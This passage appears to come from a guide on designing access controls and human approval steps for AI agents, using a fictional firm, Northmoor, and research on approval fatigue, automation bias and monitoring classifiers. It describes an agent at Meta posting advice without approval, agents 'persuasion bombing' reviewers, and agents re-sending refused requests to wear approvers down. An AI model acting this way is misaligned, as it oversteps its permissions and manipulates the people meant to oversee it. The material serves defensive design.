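6. For the next 48 hours, her account can't change bank details or request new permissions.

The help desk confirms her identity, and the head of IT, who owns the login system, is responsible for the rules. Her line manager shouldn't approve the reset, even though he knows her, because he would normally do it by replying to a message without seeing her, and he wants her back at work before payday. An intruder who had taken over his account could also approve the reset in his name. If he is with her in person, he can vouch for her, but the help desk should still decide.

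This path is hard on people who work from home. Someone who lives 200 miles from the nearest site could lose a day's work. Northmoor should give every new employee two ways to produce the second factor, because a spare key costs much less than a day of lost work.

### Granting access to a sensitive system

A factory supervisor asks for access to the staff records system so he can see who is off sick when he plans shifts. He has already logged in with two-factor authentication, so confirming his identity is easier than working out what the access would include.

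When a shift planner requests the "absence reports" permission, his manager, who runs the factory, can confirm that he plans shifts. But she probably doesn't know that the permission also gives access to medical notes and home addresses for all 400 employees. The HR director, who owns those records, does know, and can refuse the permission and offer him a weekly list of who is available, which is all he needs.

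1. The support agent asks what he is trying to do and finds the narrowest permission that would allow it.
2. Software checks whether the new permission conflicts with those he already has. For example, nobody should be able to edit supplier records and also approve payments.
3. His manager confirms that the task is part of his job.
4. The HR director sees which fields and how many people's records the permission covers, then approves it, narrows it or refuses.
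5. A separate system grants exactly what she approved, with an end date. The agent's own login can't change anyone's permissions.

If the HR director wants access for herself, someone else has to approve it, such as the finance director. She should also name a deputy, or requests will pile up during her holidays and people will start borrowing each other's logins.

The agent could leak the same records without granting anyone access. IMDA notes that login systems are usually designed for a single user, and work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions. Northmoor's support agent answers questions from everyone, so if it searches with its own broad permissions, a warehouse worker could find out the finance director's salary by asking. The software should limit each search to what the person asking may see.

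### Changing a salary account

Four days before payday, a message arrives from a machine operator's work email address, saying that he has changed banks and giving the new account details. If the message is false and the change is made, his monthly pay of £2,600 will go to the wrong account, and he will find out when his rent payment fails.

1. The support agent replies with a link to the staff portal. It doesn't accept bank details by email or chat, even from a genuine employee.
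2. The operator logs in again with both factors and enters the account himself.
3. Software looks for warning signs, such as a login reset in the past fortnight or another employee who uses the same account.
4. A payroll clerk rings him on a number that has been in his record for at least 90 days, and he reads out the new account number.
5. A second person in payroll approves the change.
6. The new account takes effect at the next payroll that is at least five working days away. This month's pay goes to the old account.
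7. The software sends a notice to his personal phone as well as his work email, because an intruder in his mailbox could delete the email.

Only the operator can say where he wants his pay to go. The payroll manager owns the record and is responsible for the checks on it. His line manager has nothing useful to add, because she doesn't know his bank details and has no reason to. Even if she truthfully confirms that he mentioned changing banks, that doesn't show that the account in the request is his.

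The wait can cause trouble if he has already closed the old account, because the payment would come back and payroll would have to resend it by hand after another call. That would inconvenience him, but less than losing a month's pay.

The call takes ten minutes of a clerk's time, which costs £5 at £30 an hour. If it stops 60% of false requests, then by the break-even rule it pays for itself when more than about one request in 300 is false (£5 / (0.6 × £2,600)).

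Northmoor should also use different agents for IT and payroll requests. IMDA suggests separating the IT help desk from HR self-service to limit what each agent can do. If one agent handled both, an impostor who deceived it once could get a new login and change the account a salary is paid into in the same conversation.

### The agent's advice at Meta

An agent without permission to change access can still cause access to change if an employee follows its advice. In March 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

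A second employee followed the advice, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. For nearly two hours, unauthorised employees could access systems that held sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data.

The agent posted without permission, which led headlines to call it "rogue". Requiring the engineer's approval might not have prevented the exposure, because the engineer had asked for the analysis and might well have found the answer convincing. It would have been better to require approval just before the second employee's change took effect, when the data's owner could have seen which employees were about to gain access.

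An employee took the step that did the damage, as in Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki, so Northmoor's process for granting access should apply no matter who suggested the change. If the factory supervisor asks a colleague in IT to open the absence reports because the support agent said it was fine, the HR director still has to approve the access.

### Periodic access reviews

People keep permissions after they stop needing them, so many organisations hold an access review every quarter or year. Each manager receives a list of their staff's permissions in each system and confirms or revokes each one. Auditors like these reviews because they leave a complete record of decisions.

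Suppose each employee at Northmoor has 25 permissions. A manager with 20 staff then has to review 500 lines, with names like "FIN_AP_RW_02". At ten seconds a line, the review takes 83 minutes, and ten seconds isn't long enough to find out what that name means. She also has an incentive to confirm the whole list, because an employee will complain the next morning if she revokes a permission he needs, but probably nobody will notice if she leaves in one he doesn't need.

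The revocation rate, the share of lines that managers revoke, is hard to interpret by itself. A rate of 2% could mean that few permissions needed revoking or that nobody read the list. Northmoor could find out which by picking 100 permissions at random before the review and having each system's owner investigate them properly. If the owners find that 12 are unnecessary and the managers revoke only two of those, the review is missing most of the permissions it should catch.

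Shortening the list of permissions that managers review would help more than reminding them to be careful. Software can remove permissions that nobody has used for 90 days, after warning the employee. When someone changes jobs, their old permissions can expire after a month unless the new manager asks to keep them. The system's owner should review the sensitive permissions still in regular use with the manager, because the owner knows what they give access to.

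The review also has to include AI agents' logins, which the process owner checks against the agents' mandates. A support agent could prepare the lists for every login except its own, translating codes such as "FIN_AP_RW_02" into "can edit supplier invoices" and adding the date of last use.

### How consistently agents follow policy

Before letting a support agent use any of these paths, Northmoor needs to know how often the agent follows the rules. τ-bench (2024), a test by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the software company Sierra, gives an agent a written policy and a set of tools for an online shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The test then compares the database with what it would contain if the agent had handled the request correctly.

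The researchers repeated each task and measured how often the agent succeeded in all k trials, which they called pass^k. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half the tasks on average. In the shop, it succeeded in all eight trials less than a quarter of the time.

Those scores are now out of date. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a success rate of 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to the test. Even at that rate, if the failures were spread evenly over the tasks, the chance of eight successes in a row would be only about 90% (0.987 to the eighth power).

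How failures are distributed across kinds of ticket matters as much as their number. Suppose two agents each average 90%. The first always handles nine kinds of ticket correctly and always fails on the tenth. Its score for eight trials, which counts only tickets handled correctly every time, is still 90%, and Northmoor can identify the tenth kind and send it to a person. The second fails one time in ten on every kind of ticket, so its score falls to 43% and nobody can tell in advance which tickets need a person.

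Repetition matters even more when the requester is an impostor. If an agent wrongly grants a reset in one attempt out of 100, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 39% chance of getting in. Northmoor's software should therefore count refusals by account rather than by conversation or phone number, since an impostor can easily start a new conversation or ring from another number. After three refusals, it should stop the agent from handling requests about that account and alert the help desk.

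Northmoor could run its own test with 40 invented tickets, including ten that the agent must refuse, and run each one eight times on a copy of its systems. Even if the agent made all 80 required refusals, its true failure rate on such tickets could plausibly be as high as 3.7%, which is far too high for resetting an administrator's login.

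## How approval turns into rubber-stamping

Northmoor's support agent may make too many mistakes to be trusted to reset an administrator's login alone, so a person has to approve each reset. That person makes resets safer only if she sometimes refuses. Approvers stop refusing for at least seven reasons, and a company that misjudges the reason will choose the wrong remedy. For example, a second approver might help when the first is tired, but not when the same screen misleads them both.

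| Failure | How it happens | What Northmoor might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Every request takes attention, and nearly all of them are harmless | Refusals dwindle through the day, or people switch the prompts off |
| Automation bias | The approver starts from the agent's answer and looks for reasons to agree | She corrects a clerk's mistake but lets the same mistake through when the agent makes it |
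| Hidden consequence | The request describes a command or a form, but not its effect | Approvers are surprised by what they approved |
| No time or authority | She can't read the evidence before the deadline, or a senior colleague overrules her | Decisions take less time than reading would |
| Approvers relying on each other | Each assumes that the other has checked | The second approver never refuses what the first has approved |
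| An approver who gains | Approval brings her a bonus or a finished project | She approves her own team's requests more readily than similar ones from elsewhere |
| Lost skill | She no longer does the work, so she can't recognise a mistake in it | She can't describe what a wrong request would look like |

### What a high approval rate means

The approval rate isn't in the table because a high one fits a good reviewer as well as a bad one. If 30 of every 1,000 requests are wrong, four reviewers might produce these results:

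| Reviewer | Requests approved | Wrong requests stopped | Correct requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 970 | 30 | 0 |
| Finds half the errors | 970 | 15 | 15 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 970 | About 1 | About 29 |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The first three approvers each approve 97% of requests. The third refuses 30 requests without reading them. Each refusal has a 3% chance of hitting a wrong request, so she stops 0.9 wrong requests on average.

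If Northmoor's finance director investigates all 30 refusals and finds that 29 of the requests were correct, he knows that the reviewer is guessing. But correct refusals don't prove that she is thorough. A reviewer who refuses only five requests, all of them wrong, has still approved the other 25 wrong ones. Northmoor can't find those in ordinary work, because nobody knows which requests were wrong.

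A change in the approval rate can also be informative. If the manager's rate rises from 97% to 99.5% in the month her queue doubles, and the agent hasn't changed, she is probably reading less.

### Fatigue, and Anthropic's figures

Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands before it ran them. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone can't show whether users are reading the prompts, so Anthropic ran an experiment.

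In one study, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor did a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it ran nothing harmful because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that judges commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. The remaining figures in this table follow by subtraction:

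| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier stopped alone, and still let 110 through.

The testers also got worse as they went on. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, little better than someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Unlike the fatigue in Turan's simulation, this decline comes from real people. But fatigue can't explain why the testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early on.

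Anthropic has an interest in this result. It sells Claude Code and says that team and enterprise customers who adopt the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests. Starting on 14 August, it also made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its paid individual and team plans, a decision the experiment supports. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment.

The post also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, in which the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

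The same earlier post, however, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had actually attempted during employees' work. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so at least some people do read the prompts. Anthropic said at the time that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully.

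The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a vendor's test environment. A developer might read more carefully when the command could delete her own project. Anthropic tried to address this by comparing real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

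None of these percentages would apply to Northmoor's accounts office. A developer may get hundreds of prompts a day in the middle of other work, each showing a line of code. The accounts payable manager decides about 48 requests a day, with an invoice and a delivery note for each. Her catch rate could be several times higher than the testers', or it could be the 14% in Northmoor's example of a weak review, and the experiment is a good reason to measure it.

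Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably because the user wanted a different design, not because the plan was dangerous. Still, the user sees a plan once, before the work begins, and can understand it without decoding a command.

Users' settings are more direct evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off. An employer can check for such rules without testing anyone.

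Several agents working at once make this worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists oversight "that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one of the failures of such systems.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias can affect even the first request an approver reviews in the morning. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested for it in 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The exercise had either four correct answers, for a fair mark of 8, or one, for a fair mark of 2. The given mark was always three points off, and anyone who read the list could see the error.

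The researchers told about half the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered a mark of their own:

| Mark already given | Average distance from the fair mark if a colleague gave it | If an AI system gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too low (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too high (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

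When the mark was too low, the difference between the two averages was 0.2 points. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and locations raised it to 0.3 points, which is the source of the study's headline figure of 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no statistically significant difference.

For anyone designing an approval path, the 1.38 matters more than the 22%. Even teachers who had the correct answers in front of them and believed a colleague had made the mistake gave marks that were off, on average, by almost half as much as the mark they were reviewing. Much of the problem comes from seeing someone else's answer first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with simulated criminal cases. Incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's verdicts, particularly when they saw the advice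 before reaching a verdict.

Teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to a harsh AI mark. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, calls this "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The paper is more cautious because the estimates for some groups overlap. Northmoor shouldn't choose its approvers by age on this evidence, but it also shouldn't assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

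Goulas and colleagues point out that the teachers' task was easier than most real reviews because the list revealed the answer. The teachers also had no stake in the result beyond a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Real pupils, real deadlines and ambiguous answers could make teachers defer more or less.

In a second experiment, by contrast, people intervened often but in the wrong cases. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test, using a short profile of each. For each pupil, participants received an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

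The second group changed 63% of the estimates, so few of its members were rubber-stamping. Yet their predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that could change nothing. They were also slightly less likely to change the worst estimates:

| Estimate | How often people changed it | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Small error | 64% | 11.3 percentile points |
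| Large error (26 points or more) | 60% | 9.6 percentile points |

The participants couldn't tell which estimates were bad, because they had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model and nobody told them how earlier predictions had turned out. Large errors came from things the profile didn't show, such as a pupil being far better at maths than her background suggested.

In the paper, participants were as likely to adjust the model's estimates as another person's, but when they did, they changed the model's by about 0.9 points less. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the authors' own summary on Oxford Law Blogs, says participants were less likely to adjust the model's estimates, which the paper doesn't quite support.

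### Explanations that persuade

At Citibank, three people approved a form that didn't show that nearly $900m would leave the bank. When an AI agent's request omits its consequences in this way, having the agent explain itself is an unreliable fix, because the explanation comes from the same system that may have made a mistake and can make the approver less likely to notice it.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a real competition for health projects run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, 72 experts and 156 less specialised volunteers screened 48 entries, making 3,002 decisions in all. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the same recommendation with a written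 rationale.

Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended than those without, especially when it recommended rejection. The AI's rationales increased this compliance but didn't improve the decisions. Rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria had the most influence, which suggests that people treated a coherent explanation as evidence.

In the 2025 version of the paper, screeners did better with AI than without it, whether or not they saw a rationale. In the 2026 version, as summarised in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), they did better than unaided screeners only when the AI gave recommendations without a rationale. In both versions, adding a rationale did not improve decisions.

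The screeners read the rationale instead of the entry. According to the paper, as quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), explanations suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the system's advice, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

The study measured correctness by an expert panel's verdict, which is a weakness because nobody knows whether the rejected projects would have succeeded. Deferring to the AI system's bare recommendations improved decisions on average, because the system agreed with the panel more often than unaided screeners did. But deference does more harm in an approval path, because the approver is there to catch the agent's mistakes.

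Both the teachers and the screeners deferred to the machine most when it was strict. This should worry employers whose software recommends rejecting job applicants and insurers whose software recommends refusing claims. A supplier's statement may reveal a wrong payment, but a wrongly rejected applicant goes elsewhere and the reviewer never learns of the mistake.

Questioning the agent may not help much either. MIT Sloan describes "persuasion bombing", in which a language model responds to a person's checks with stronger arguments for its original answer until the person gives in. If Northmoor's manager asks the invoice agent whether it is sure about the cartons, a more confident reply gives her no new information, but a call to the warehouse would.

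### No time to read, and Cigna's denials

Northmoor's manager had 40 seconds for each payment on the afternoon of the run, which put her close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had less time than that.

The case became public in March 2023, when the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on an approved list, the system marked the claim for denial. A company doctor then had to sign off the denial, and could do so in batches without opening the patient's file.

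According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At even two minutes each, the claims would have taken 10,000 hours. The company can't have expected its doctors to read the files, whatever its procedures required.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, without AI, that helped it pay doctors faster. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. This account is true but incomplete, because patients whose claims Cigna refused could still receive the bill. The absence of AI matters little here, since a system still proposed a decision and a qualified person put her name to it without time to form a view.

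Patients brought a class action in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of it but let others continue. In one of the remaining parts, the patients argued that signing off an algorithm's denials in bulk didn't meet the terms of their insurance plans, under which a medical director decides whether treatment is necessary. The judge did not rule on whether their account was correct.

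A lack of authority is harder to spot than a lack of time, because an approver without authority may still take as long as she likes. At Northmoor it might show up when the manager refuses a payment and the sales director gets the finance director to release it. If that happens three times, the manager will probably stop refusing that kind of payment. The finance director should count how many of the manager's refusals were later reversed, and how many of those reversals turned out to be right.

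### Approvers who rely on each other

A company may add a second approver if one tired approver isn't enough. Two people who each catch 60% of wrong payments would together catch 84% if they checked independently, because the second would catch 60% of what the first missed. In practice, the second approver sees the first one's name and may check less carefully, and the first may do the same because someone else will look. If that lowers each person's catch rate to 35%, the pair stops 58% of wrong payments, slightly less than the 60% caught by one person who believes nobody else will check.

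A second person can be less of a safeguard than expected. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, put professional pilots in a flight simulator in which the automated systems sometimes failed or gave false information. Two-person crews were prone to automation bias, as pilots flying alone had been. Neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify what the automation reported made a difference.

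Northmoor can look at the order and timing of decisions. If the second approver usually decides within seconds of the first and hasn't refused anything since March, she is probably relying on her colleague's decision instead of checking the payment. The company could have the software hide the first decision from her on some days and compare her record on those days with her record on others. If she starts refusing payments that the first approver passed, she had been relying on him.

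Hiding the first decision doesn't help when the approvers share the same mistaken belief, as Citibank's staff did about their loan software.

### An approver who gains

The person approving an action sometimes has an interest in approving it. Cigna's doctors worked for the company that kept the money when they signed a denial. Often the interest is smaller and more ordinary. A project manager might approve an agent's change to the website because her launch is on Friday, or a sales manager might approve an agent's discount because his commission depends on the sale. Neither has to be dishonest. They may just stop checking once they have found a good reason to approve.

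A lending experiment suggests how this can work. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes how people acting as loan officers saw pairs of loan requests, one of which an algorithm had classified as low-risk and the other as high-risk. They could follow the algorithm or override it and approve both loans, and they could view an explanation of the factors behind the prediction before deciding. Some participants, chosen at random, would receive a higher bonus if the borrower repaid.

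HBS AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes research by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, who found that people avoid such explanations even when they are available. A loan officer who expects to earn more by following the algorithm has a reason not to look, because the explanation might show that the algorithm relied on something uncomfortable, such as the borrower's race. She would then have to choose between earning more and following her conscience.

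To detect this at Northmoor, the finance director could compare managers' approval rates for similar requests. Suppose the head of marketing approves 99% of her own team's requests for new software, while other managers approve 85% of similar ones. Her team may just be well organised, so he could have someone outside marketing review a sample of 40 of its requests. If that person refuses six, the team's requests need a different approver.

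### Losing the skill to judge

The last failure takes years to develop. Northmoor's accounts payable manager matched invoices by hand for a decade before she became an approver, so she knows that one supplier always bills for pallets twice. Her successor will probably have started after the agent took over the matching, so even if he is just as careful, he won't know to look for errors like this.

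The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which is when the work is hardest. She called this an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It cites experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns other kinds of automation or comes from users' self-reports.

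The clearest measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in who came for examination could explain part of the fall.

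Approval may turn into rubber-stamping faster as AI improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with professional recruiters, examined what happens as the quality of AI assistance rises. The HBS AI Institute concludes from it that a person and an AI system working together may not improve as much as the system's own accuracy does. Northmoor's manager has less reason to stay alert with an agent that makes five mistakes in 1,000 than with one that makes 50. The five may also be harder to find if the new agent no longer makes the obvious mistakes.

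Northmoor might first notice the lost skill when someone asks the new manager what would make him refuse an invoice and he says "if the agent flagged a problem". The finance director could also give him 20 old invoices to match by hand, without seeing the agent's answer, and compare his results with those of the person he replaced.

### Whether a weak reviewer is worse than none

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that failures like these undermine the rules that call for human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how governments may use algorithms. He claims that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by assuming they can. An agency can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable by pointing to the official who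 makes the final decision, and that official takes the blame when the algorithm goes wrong.

Sele and Chugunova's experiment gives this second claim some support. People chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time when they had to submit the estimate unchanged, and about 73% of the time when they could adjust it. They also rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100 when they could adjust the estimate, compared with 41 when they couldn't, although the adjusted predictions were slightly worse.

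Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal. Green doesn't want governments to remove the reviewers and keep using the algorithms.

The best reply to Green is that a rule requiring human review can be worth having even if reviewers fall far short of what it promises. A reviewer who stops 14% of dangerous commands prevents some damage if there is no other safeguard. A named reviewer also gives a rejected applicant someone to appeal to, and a legal duty to review forces the organisation to keep records that a court can examine. There would have been much less to sue Cigna over without the records of what its doctors signed and how fast.

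This reply works only if the organisation would have used the same system in the same way without a reviewer. If Northmoor's finance director raises the limit on the agent's payment requests from £4,000 to £100,000 only because the manager signs them, the manager's weak review has increased the company's risk. Before he relies on her approval to raise a limit, he should know what share of wrong payments she catches.

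Review also sometimes works, and some of the evidence comes from small changes to the reviewer's task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which researchers told some participants in a classification task that the AI might be wrong. Of those participants, 93% said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the rest, and the warning made people less likely to take on the AI's bias. Warnings are easy to add, although the pilots' results suggest that they don't always help.

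Explanations can help too, if they describe something the reviewer needs to judge. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that participants made better parole decisions when they saw explanations about the fairness of a recommendation. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations, which they accept limits how far the result applies to real systems.

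Professionals don't always defer to automated recommendations, either. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when they received a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, but patient information that the AI lacked did.

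The radiologists differed from the Swiss students in expertise, but they also had information that the model lacked. The students had only the facts that the model had already used, and their changes made its predictions worse. Northmoor's manager is in the students' position when she rereads the invoice that the agent has already read. If she rings the warehouse, she may learn something the agent didn't know, which puts her closer to the radiologists' position.

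## Designing a review that can refuse, testing it, and knowing when to replace it

On a busy afternoon, Northmoor's manager will probably ring the warehouse only if the approval request gives her a reason to. Many requests show the supplier's name, a statement that everything matches and an "Approve" button.

### What the approver needs to see

A request that a reviewer can sensibly refuse states what the action would affect, the current state, exactly what would change, the evidence for the change, what the change would lead to, and whether anyone could undo it.

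Take the hinge maker's $3,200 invoice with the new bank account. A clerk has already rung the contact on file, and a second clerk has to decide whether to change the supplier record. She might receive either of these requests:

| Field | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Hinge maker, $3,200 invoice | The bank account in the hinge maker's supplier record |
| Present state | Not shown | Account ending 871, in use since 2022; last payment on 15 September; all payments now on hold |
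| Exact change | "Update details and pay" | Replace the account ending 871 with one ending 356, at a different bank; this request pays nothing |
| Evidence | "Details verified. Confidence: 97%" | The new account comes from the invoice. On 13 October a clerk rang the contact on file, on a number unchanged since 2022, and he read out the account ending 356. Her note is attached. |
| Consequence | Not shown | This invoice and all later ones, about $60,000 a year, go to the new account |
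| Can anyone undo it? | Not shown | The record, yes; money sent to a wrong account may be lost |
| Choices | Approve | Approve, refuse or ask a question |

The poor request uses one button for two decisions, so a clerk who is satisfied with the invoice also approves the account. "Verified" might mean only that the agent compared the invoice with the email it came in. The good request shows who rang whom and on what number. If nobody had made the call, there would be a visible gap in the evidence field.

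Software should use the supplier record and the pending instruction to fill in the target, the present state and the change. The agent can attach documents, but it shouldn't be able to mark anything as verified.

IMDA advises keeping requests short and clear instead of giving approvers long logs or raw data. It also suggests including the action's risk or a confidence score. An untested score of 97% would mostly lead the clerk to approve, so Northmoor should leave the score out until it has shown, on its own invoices, that low scores identify wrong requests.

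Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complicated commands, including their side effects, in plain language. In IMDA's example, it explains that a database backup command will not change the original database. That is the right thing to tell a developer, but a dry run is better evidence of what a command will do than the agent's own account.

Approvers sometimes need an option besides yes and no. IMDA suggests letting people edit a complex plan before the agent carries it out. This works well for a draft schedule or a piece of research but badly for payments, because a manager who corrects an amount and then approves it has both prepared and approved the payment. Northmoor should therefore send any payment a manager edits to a second approver.

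Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. If approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a form with five compulsory boxes, a tired approver may approve an invoice they would otherwise refuse, just to avoid the form.

### Tying an approval to one action

Suppose the second clerk approves the change at 11:40 and the software makes it at 14:00. If the system records only that she approved "the hinge maker's bank change", anyone who can edit the pending request in those two hours can replace the account ending 356 with another, and the record will show her name against an account she never saw.

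Northmoor can prevent this in four steps:

1. When the clerk approves, the software calculates a fingerprint of the request. This is a short code worked out from the full contents, which changes if anyone alters a single digit. Engineers call it a hash.
2. It stores the fingerprint with her identity, the time and an expiry time, somewhere the agent can't write to.
3. Just before making the change, the system that holds the supplier record recalculates the fingerprint from the instruction it has received. It also checks that the old account is still the one she saw.
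4. If everything agrees and the approval hasn't expired, the system makes the change once and cancels the approval.

Cancelling the approval after use matters most for payments. If the connection to the bank fails halfway, an agent may reasonably try again, and an approval that still works would let it pay the same $3,200 twice.

An approval's expiry time should depend on how fast the facts behind it go out of date. An approval to change a supplier's account might last until the end of the next working day, while one to run a script on a busy database might last fifteen minutes. A long expiry avoids some repeated reviews, but it may leave the approver responsible for an action taken after the situation she reviewed has changed.

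If nobody answers, the request should lapse and the action shouldn't happen. HM Treasury applies this rule to spending consents, and IMDA recommends it for agents. The record should distinguish a lapse from a refusal, because a manager who lets 30 requests lapse while on holiday hasn't reviewed any of them. The software should tell the person who needs the action that the request has lapsed, check the current state again, and then send the request to a named deputy.

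The drawback is that if 2% of Northmoor's 1,000 monthly requests lapse, about 20 suppliers are paid late. For some actions, such as restarting a failed server, doing nothing can cause more harm than a mistake. Northmoor should permit those actions in advance, as it did for the ordering website, so that it never has to treat silence as consent.

An agent can also wear down an approver by repeating a refused request. The software should reject the repeat unless the evidence has changed, and it should report repeated attempts to the process owner. Otherwise, one careless approval in ten attempts would let the action go ahead.

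### Measures that keep a review real

A well-designed request still depends on someone reading it. Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies. The six below are the ones an ordinary finance office could adopt, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

| Measure | At Northmoor | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The manager enters the amount she would pay before she sees the agent's figure | Experiments on the measure itself |
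| Written reasons | She records a fact she had to find out | Experiments on accountability in general; advice for this use |
| Load limits | No more than 50 reviews a day | Evidence that long sessions hurt; advice on the limit |
| Rotation | Approvers swap between reviewing and matching by hand | Advice |
| Separation of roles | Nobody approves a request that helps their own targets | Long practice in finance; experiments on incentives |
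| Practice without the system | Each approver matches 20 invoices a month unaided | Evidence that skill fades; advice on the remedy |

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice has the best support. Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before reaching a verdict. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. They didn't eliminate it, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this dislike is a real obstacle.

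The task was easy and nobody's job depended on it, so Northmoor shouldn't expect the same effect on invoices. Having reviewers work out the amount before they see the agent's might add two minutes to each review, or 33 hours a month for all 1,000 invoices. Doing this only for the 100 or so invoices over £15,000 would add a little over three hours a month.

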